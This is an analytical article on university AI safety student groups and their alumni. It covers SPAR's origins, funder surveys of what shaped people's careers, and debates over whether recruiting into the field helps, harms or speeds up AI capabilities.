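Gabriel Mukobi was co-president of Stanford EA and SAIA at the same time, according to his EA Forum profile. By May 2024 he was a research fellow at RAND, a policy research organization, and was due to start a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley under Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song. He described his subject as technical research that makes advanced AI easier to govern.

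One example is a wargame that Gabriel Mukobi and his colleagues designed to test whether language models would escalate military and diplomatic conflicts if governments used them in a crisis. Stanford HAI's page *Gabriel Mukobi* lists a policy brief on the study. A simulation is the obvious choice because real crises are rare and nobody would want to run this experiment in one. But the designers decide which actions are available and how to describe them, and a model may respond to the wording as much as to the danger.

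Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* lists two more people from Stanford. Felipe Calero Forero, who graduated in computer science in 2023, formerly researched AI policy and the governance of computing power at GovAI and RAND. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who did as much as almost anyone to build these groups, ran Stanford EA and then set up AI safety programming at Harvard and MIT. He now works on strengthening democracy at Civitech.

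The other three alumni entries on the Stanford page are placeholders, all headed "Alumni Name". The sample text in one describes a grantmaker at a major foundation.

### Grantmaking

Max Nadeau is an associate program officer at Coefficient Giving, where he handles technical AI safety grants. He had thought since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he didn't know anyone was working on making it safe until he met people at Harvard who were. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, taught him practical machine learning.

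In 2022 he went to a small workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tao Lin offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp. He had three weeks to learn the material. He expected to be in the Bay Area for three days but stayed six weeks, then took a semester off to work at Redwood as an intern. During the internship he got to know Ajeya Cotra, and she had offered him a job by the time he graduated.

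Cotra, a former student organizer, hired Nadeau, a member of a later group, at the grantmaker that funds such groups. The hire shows how small the field was. Nadeau had research experience by then, and Cotra had seen him work, which is a sounder basis for hiring than an interview. But this route was open mainly to people who had been invited to the right workshop.

### How SPAR began

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people who want to do AI safety research with experienced mentors. It grew out of a research programme that Berkeley students ran in spring 2023, using a name and materials that Mukobi and Aaron Scher had shared from Stanford.

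The Berkeley organizers had noticed that other university groups kept struggling to find mentors and enough time to run research programmes. SPAR (2023) sets out their solution, in which several universities would share the administration and a single pool of applicants. Graduate students and MATS fellows would also act as mentors, since supervising undergraduates on a well-planned project doesn't require a famous researcher.

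The first mentors came from organizations including CHAI, Redwood and Anthropic. Students new to AI safety had to take the club's course alongside their project. Berkeley students could earn academic credit through Stuart Russell, the group's faculty adviser.

The organizers began preparing only about a month before term. One of them had expected three to five projects but got about a dozen, and ended up doing most of the work. Mentors ran their own projects, which saved the organizers a lot of time during the term, but the organizers often couldn't tell when a project was going off track.

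That autumn the Berkeley, Stanford and Georgia Tech groups ran SPAR together and opened it to students around the world. SPAR reported that the first round had 18 projects. SPAR (2024) then announced that a small team outside the university groups would run the programme and that it would admit non-students. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, including some on biosecurity, and SPAR called it the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship so far. Participants work remotely and part-time for three months.

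That is about ten times as many projects as Berkeley had in 2023. It shows that many mentors are willing to take part, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the research or of how many participants found jobs. Berkeley's organizers argued that a project's results help show who has the potential to be a researcher. One reader of their post replied that such evaluations can be noisy. The reader was especially wary of treating bad results as a sign of low potential, and added that good results sometimes owe a lot to luck or collaborators.

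Student groups have started several other training programmes. *Why not just send people to Bluedot* (gergo, 2025) lists many of them, including LASR Labs, a research programme that grew out of Oxford's AI safety group. Gergo, who runs AI safety groups in Hungary, suspects that most of the field's training organizations began in local groups. The list supports the idea that local groups can produce useful organizations, but it can't show how often they do, because it leaves out the groups that produced nothing.

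The Cambridge AI Safety Hub has kept its training programmes in-house and hired staff to run them. In July 2025 it was looking for a manager to help create "a reliable pipeline from education to real jobs" (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025). The hub also recruits from well beyond the university (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, *What I love about AI safety fieldbuilding at Cambridge*, 2025), so some of the people it trains were never Cambridge students.

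### Current posts

The table covers people whose current post is confirmed by a 2026 source. It leaves out Mukobi, Jurkovic and Marsh, whose last known posts date from 2024 or about 2025. MATS and Stanford EA do not date their biographies, so entries based on them use the dates of archived copies.

| Name | Group role | Current post | Date of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xander Davies | Founder, HAIST | Leader of a red team, UK AI Security Institute | May 2026, The New York Times |
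| Sam Marks | Member, AISST | Leader of the Cognitive Oversight team, Anthropic | June 2026, MATS |
| Gabriel Wu | Director, AISST | Alignment researcher, OpenAI | August 2026, MATS |
| Naomi Bashkansky | Director of technical programs, AISST | Founding researcher, Conduit | August 2026, CTech |
| Adam Kaufman | Member, HAIST | Member of technical staff, Redwood Research | 2026, Bergal |
| Romeo Dean | Reading group and fellowship leader, AISST | Researcher, AI Futures Project | May 2026, MATS |
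| Max Nadeau | Part of Harvard's AI safety community | Associate program officer in technical AI safety, Coefficient Giving | 2026, Bergal |
| Kuhan Jeyapragasan | Ran Stanford EA; set up AI safety programming at Harvard and MIT | Works on strengthening democracy, Civitech | August 2026, Stanford EA |

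## How far the groups explain these careers

A list of alumni in good jobs can't show that a student group led them to those jobs. Some would have found AI safety without a group, and others were influenced more by a book or a friend. The funder's argument for recruiting depends on how many careers the groups changed, and by how much.

### The multiplier argument

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal starts from what people in the field call the multiplier effect. If you spend a little time persuading an equally able friend to work on AI safety for life, instead of spending that time on AI safety yourself, you nearly double your impact. If careers last 40 years and the persuasion takes one, you work 39 years and your friend works 40, for a total of 79 years instead of 40.

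Bergal calls this the naive version. It works only if the direct work you give up is not too valuable and you can persuade people as talented as you are. Most of her evidence is about persuasion. She relies on intuition for the value of the direct work, and says she has no rigorous way to make the comparison. She thinks many of the people who only just get hired by Redwood, METR, Anthropic's safety teams and similar employers could start, or help start, organizations that recruit and train others, and would do more good there.

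Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told her he didn't know how many of them were capable of that. But he thought MATS, which trains researchers, had been at least competitive with Redwood, which employs them, as a way to get more safety research done.

The argument also leaves out what the friend would have done otherwise. That hardly matters to Bergal's case if the friend was going into finance, as Neel Nanda nearly did. It matters more if the friend has ten years' experience of feeding the homeless, an example raised by a commenter who had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests. Someone replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk. Such a switch can succeed, then, but public health still loses the work those doctors would have done.

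*Now what*, an essay by a researcher who used to plan such recruiting, points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. Recruiting is therefore valuable only if it eventually leads to someone doing the work. This doesn't refute Bergal, who is asking where a few more people would be most useful.

### What the funder's surveys measured

In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. They included staff of AI companies and people early in their careers. Without prompting, 82 of them (25%) named a university group among their top four influences. That was the most common answer, ahead of 80,000 Hours with 66 (20%) and EA conferences with 38 (12%).

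Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do recruiting and training themselves. She also notes that respondents knew a funder of such work was asking, which may have made them think of the things it funds, and that the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Only six people named MATS, which was still tiny for most of that period.

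The figures cover universities everywhere and do not separate AI safety clubs from EA clubs. Because the AI safety clubs at these five universities began only in 2022, most of the 82 people probably meant an EA club.

In an earlier survey, from 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people how much various influences had helped or hindered them. It gave ten points for "helped a lot", three for "helped" and one for "slightly helped", and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the groups' points. Their share was 53% when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to people whose careers it considered more valuable. Including Berkeley would add about four percentage points to the weighted share.

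These are shares of the credit given to groups, which was a modest part of the total. Groups and discussion forums together got 10–20% of the credit across the 34 influences on the funder's list, while organizations got 60–70%. A fair number of the people who credited a group had also founded or organized it, and some said this was why it mattered to them. Many of the alumni described here also ran their clubs, so the benefit to them may have come from organizing, which a club can offer to only a few students.

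The ranking of local and student groups also depended on how the question was asked. They came first, or tied for first, when people answered unprompted, but fourth or seventh when people chose from a list. Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 survey with Claire Zabel, was more suspicious of the prompted answers, because people asked whether an organization helped them may instead answer whether they like it. He still recommended giving the different measures about equal weight. The 2023 result that Bergal published comes from an unprompted question, the kind on which local and student groups had ranked highest.

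Neither survey gives a success rate. For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy and its advisers picked 242 people whose careers they thought especially promising, offered each $200, and got 217 replies. The high response rate reduces the risk of bias from who replied, but not from how people were chosen. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose warned that the result was "primarily data about success stories" and captured very little about people who had started towards this work and then left.

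If the 82 people in the 2023 survey came from groups with 1,000 members in total, the success rate would be about 8%. If the groups had 20,000 members, the rate would be 0.4%, but the survey results would be the same. Total membership is unlikely to be small, because the Harvard and MIT clubs alone enrolled about 130 people in one term.

Measuring the groups' influence would require comparing members with similar students at universities that had no group. Even a success rate would not measure it, because able students who are already worried about AI are the most likely to join.

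### What the alumni credit

Bergal also asked her interviewees what had mattered most in their careers. She partly cherry-picked them, so their accounts can show how a group helps but not how often it does.

Adam Kaufman of Redwood gives his club, HAIST, the most credit. He calls it "probably fairly counterfactual" for him, and imagines that without it he would have been more depressed and confused about what to do. He also credits his current job to a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub at a club retreat, but says he could not have got the job without first interning at Redwood.

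Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, says HAIST's members "made sure to bump me to apply to things", and he thinks this made him much more likely to attend Redwood's interpretability bootcamp. Max Nadeau says that meeting Harvard's existing AI safety community was "really counterfactual", because he had only a vague intention before it showed him a field with people in it. He also credits the Bay Area workshop that led him to Redwood, and calls his attendance at it extremely random.

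Nanda's list is longer and starts with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel that he read at 14 and that led him to effective altruism. It continues with a summer camp at 17 or 18, friends in Cambridge's EA group, a call with 80,000 Hours and his year of internships. The call put him in touch with people working on AI safety, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to approach. He doesn't estimate how much of his career is due to the Cambridge group, which would be hard to do.

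Most of these people already had some interest before they joined. Nadeau and Catherine Brewer did, and Kaufman had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, though he didn't expect it in his lifetime. This is some evidence against Gabriel Mukobi's assumption that able students do other things because nobody has told them about alignment. In these cases the groups mostly gave them friends who took the subject seriously and introductions to people who could offer work.

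The groups sometimes did this for people who never joined. Aric Floyd, who did not have time for Stanford's EA group, says it mattered that people at Stanford asked him in particular to help with their recruiting elsewhere.

Only Brewer estimates the effect in time, guessing that Oxford's group led Brewer to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. That is 1.25% of a 40-year career, so crediting the group with the whole career would greatly overstate its effect.

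The multiplier argument looks much weaker at that rate. If an organizer with a 40-year career gives up one year to bring a friend in six months early, the total is 39.5 years of work, less than the organizer could have done alone. The organizer would need to bring in two such friends to break even. But student organizers usually reach more than two people, and they give up time at university rather than a year of their best research.

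Six months may also be too low an estimate for Brewer. The earlier start led to two fellowships and then a job, and a student who is ready half a year later may find the place taken. A six-month head start also matters more if AI systems take over most safety research within five years, because it would then be a tenth of the useful career.

### Recruits who make AI more powerful

A commenter on Bergal's essay raised the same worry that HAIST's organizers had about their own members, asking how many recruits end up working on capabilities. Another commenter answered much as Mukobi had, but with invented numbers. If the world had 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a training programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

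The same 500 people add 50% to the number of safety researchers and 5% to the number of capabilities researchers. But the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is a lenient test, because it would improve even if nine recruits went into capabilities for every one who went into safety. A stricter test is how much safety work gets done before dangerous AI arrives. If 5% more capabilities researchers make progress 5% faster, safety researchers have slightly less time, but because there are 50% more of them, they still do about 43% more work in total.

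In practice, more people also seem to go into safety work than capabilities work. The commenter cited an analysis of MATS alumni in which 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and 1.4% on capabilities. A later comment from someone at MATS gave a lower ratio of eight safety jobs to every capabilities job.

Like Mukobi's version, this argument is weakest on exceptional recruits, since one person who founds a leading AI company could outweigh hundreds who join safety teams. Another commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if those companies count, recruiting has probably done more harm than good so far. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts harms that broadly must do the same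 for benefits, including a community that had worked on the problem for years before most people took it seriously.

Bergal gave a similar answer. She doubts that AI would have arrived much later without the movement, and thinks the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them. She also expects new recruits to speed AI up much less than the early ones did, now that so many other people and so much other money have gone into the field. That seems right. But her claim about the past is a guess, as is the claim that the movement did net harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

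The Anchorage Daily News described Open Philanthropy's original plan as building a pipeline of young people who would join top companies and agitate for change from the inside. This is difficult for safety staff if their company decides what they may publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee recalls policy, communications and legal staff combing through research for anything unflattering, and says this affected which projects people were willing to start.

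The usual defence of working at AI companies is that they have the most advanced models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be at the companies to work on such models, although some employees report having little more access than academics.

Habryka thinks recruiting is bad when it sends people mainly to places whose incentives favour building more powerful AI, and good when it sends them where the main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that test, a post at the UK AI Security Institute is much easier to defend than one on OpenAI's alignment team, even if the daily work is similar. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic paper on the movement, opens with a case that would be even harder to defend. In it, an imaginary student joins a campus group, takes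 a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading about how to make them safer.

### Too many researchers, perhaps too late

Kairos, which now supports most AI safety student groups, argued in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (April 2026) that the field is short of competent generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. Ambitious students instead pursue research and policy fellowships, which employers recognize, and then become full-time researchers even when research doesn't suit them. In response, Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation announced a residency for generalists.

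Kairos stands to benefit from this diagnosis because it provides the remedy. But it is also partly criticizing its own work, since it runs SPAR, which trains researchers. When Transformer looked at the field, applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years, and getting in was nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Many people who want to do research evidently can't find a place. That weakens the case for a club that adds more applicants, unless it finds much better ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, also reports a shortage of senior people, whom an undergraduate club can't produce quickly. It warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable.

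AI progress may leave newcomers even less time. One reader of Bergal's essay guessed that half the people who began studying AI safety in the following year would never become as good at research as the best AI systems. The reader expected AI to match top experts in 2028 and would already have moved money away from introductory programmes.

Others replied that most of the field's impact doesn't come from research, and that capable newcomers use AI models to learn faster. The original commenter accepted that the problem is much smaller for policy and communications. Bergal thinks the problem applies mainly to school pupils, because she has seen many people, including some university students, go from first contact to useful work in under a year.

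Her reply addresses the delay, but only partly addresses the competition from AI. A student may become useful by today's standards within a year, but by then AI may do the same job more cheaply. Ajeya Cotra's November 2026 estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes that seem more likely than it did in March. It also strengthens Kairos's case for teaching skills other than research.

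A related complaint is that people get stuck after the introductory course. *Now what* describes students who believed that a few courses in a row would make them researchers, then found it very hard to get into MATS or similar programs. The essay attributes this to organizers who have never done research and so can't help students through its uncertainties. HAIST is a partial exception because its facilitators have research training. MATS and SPAR deal with the problem more directly, and the essay describes both favorably, but they help only the people they admit.

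### Critics at Stanford and beyond

Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who has studied nuclear war and climate change, helped create the university's class on preventing human extinction and launch SERI. He had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found some of them more concerned that AI might destroy humanity.

It bothered Edwards that the movement's online forums worked as a kind of peer review without expert reviewers. He told the Anchorage Daily News in 2023 that this created an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". He noted that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment at Stanford as a regular class, not one run by students or outside experts. He still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but because of ChatGPT he now believed there should be room to think about AI safety.

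Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, objected to the priorities themselves. "The conversation is just hijacked," she told the paper. She and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already causing, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage and models that use artists' work without paying for it.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that harms like algorithmic racism deserve a robust response but share a root cause with the larger risks, which is that AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. He said the funder had focused on the larger risks partly because others saw them as speculative and neglected them, as they had neglected pandemics before the coronavirus.

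Levine's common cause applies to the mortgage algorithm, if nobody meant it to discriminate, but not to the artists, whose work companies took on purpose. More alignment research would not get the artists paid, so his answer doesn't refute Gebru's point about where talented students go. Levine's point about neglect was fair when the funder began this work in 2016, but it has become weaker as the subject has become popular.

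### One social network

People who meet through student groups later hire, fund and evaluate one another. *Transformer* gives METR as an example. Several METR researchers used to work for the kind of company whose models METR tests. METR has also hired from 80,000 Hours and from Coefficient Giving, from which it later hired Cotra. The people *Transformer* interviewed generally thought that their colleagues handled these ties in good faith, but the article argues that the ties at least create the appearance of conflicts of interest. *Transformer* is also part of this network, and it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

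Close ties save time, which is an advantage in a field whose members believe they have only a few years. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said he has to vet a stranger from the internet but can just message someone he knows.

The drawback is that friends may make the same mistakes. *Now what* illustrates this with the social scientist Scott Page's theorem that a group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. If the right answer is 10, two people who guess 8 and 12 are each off by two, but their average is exactly right. If both guess 12, each is still off by two, and so is their average. The theorem is only an analogy, because research is not a matter of averaging guesses, but it suggests why five clubs that share a syllabus and send people to the same few mentors could add many researchers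 without adding many new ideas.

Bergal concedes that recruiting can do other kinds of harm. Recruiters may misrepresent the ideas, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency founder who was one of EA's largest donors, as a substantial negative. Her best guess is that the good has outweighed these harms, but she doesn't give her evidence.

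### New groups in 2026

Organizers now use the 2023 survey to argue for expansion. Chin and Rodskog (2026) announced the Kairos-funded AI Safety Seeding Initiative on 16 July 2026 in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*. They cited the survey's finding that university groups were the most common career influence, and reported that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group. Even among the top 30, the universities without a group had about 200,000 students.

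They believe that many of these places already have people capable of founding a group, but that these people don't know about the available support, or are put off by the work and by having to become "the AI safety person" on campus. The initiative searches for them online and through referrals, assesses them in a short call, and helps them find co-organizers and plan the group. Founders can then apply for Pathfinder, Kairos's fellowship for group leaders. The initiative's list of 36 priority universities and colleges includes Duke, the University of Pennsylvania, Michigan State and Grinnell.

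Bergal advised against assuming that the influences in her survey would work equally well now, though she thinks student groups are still very effective and badly neglected. The 2020 results are another reason for caution, because groups at four famous universities received so much of the credit. Those groups had an advantage in being older than most, which explains some of their lead, but students elsewhere, such as at Grinnell, may still not get the same results with the same syllabus.

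The Georgia Tech group is a more encouraging precedent. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members of their group went into AI safety roles in one academic year. The count is their own, and they call the year an outlier.

The initiative could also help fill the gap in the surveys. Somebody could record how many students from each university entered the field before and after a group opened there, and do the same for universities still waiting for one. Comparing the two would give far better evidence of the groups' influence than more interviews with people who stayed.

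By early August, a student at Pennsylvania was trying to restart the AI safety group there. In *Help re-start AI safety at UPenn*, Hazem (2026) thanked the initiative and people at EA conferences for encouraging this. Hazem had earlier tried to find students to start EA groups at four other colleges near Philadelphia, without success at any of them. One of the four, Swarthmore, is on the initiative's list.
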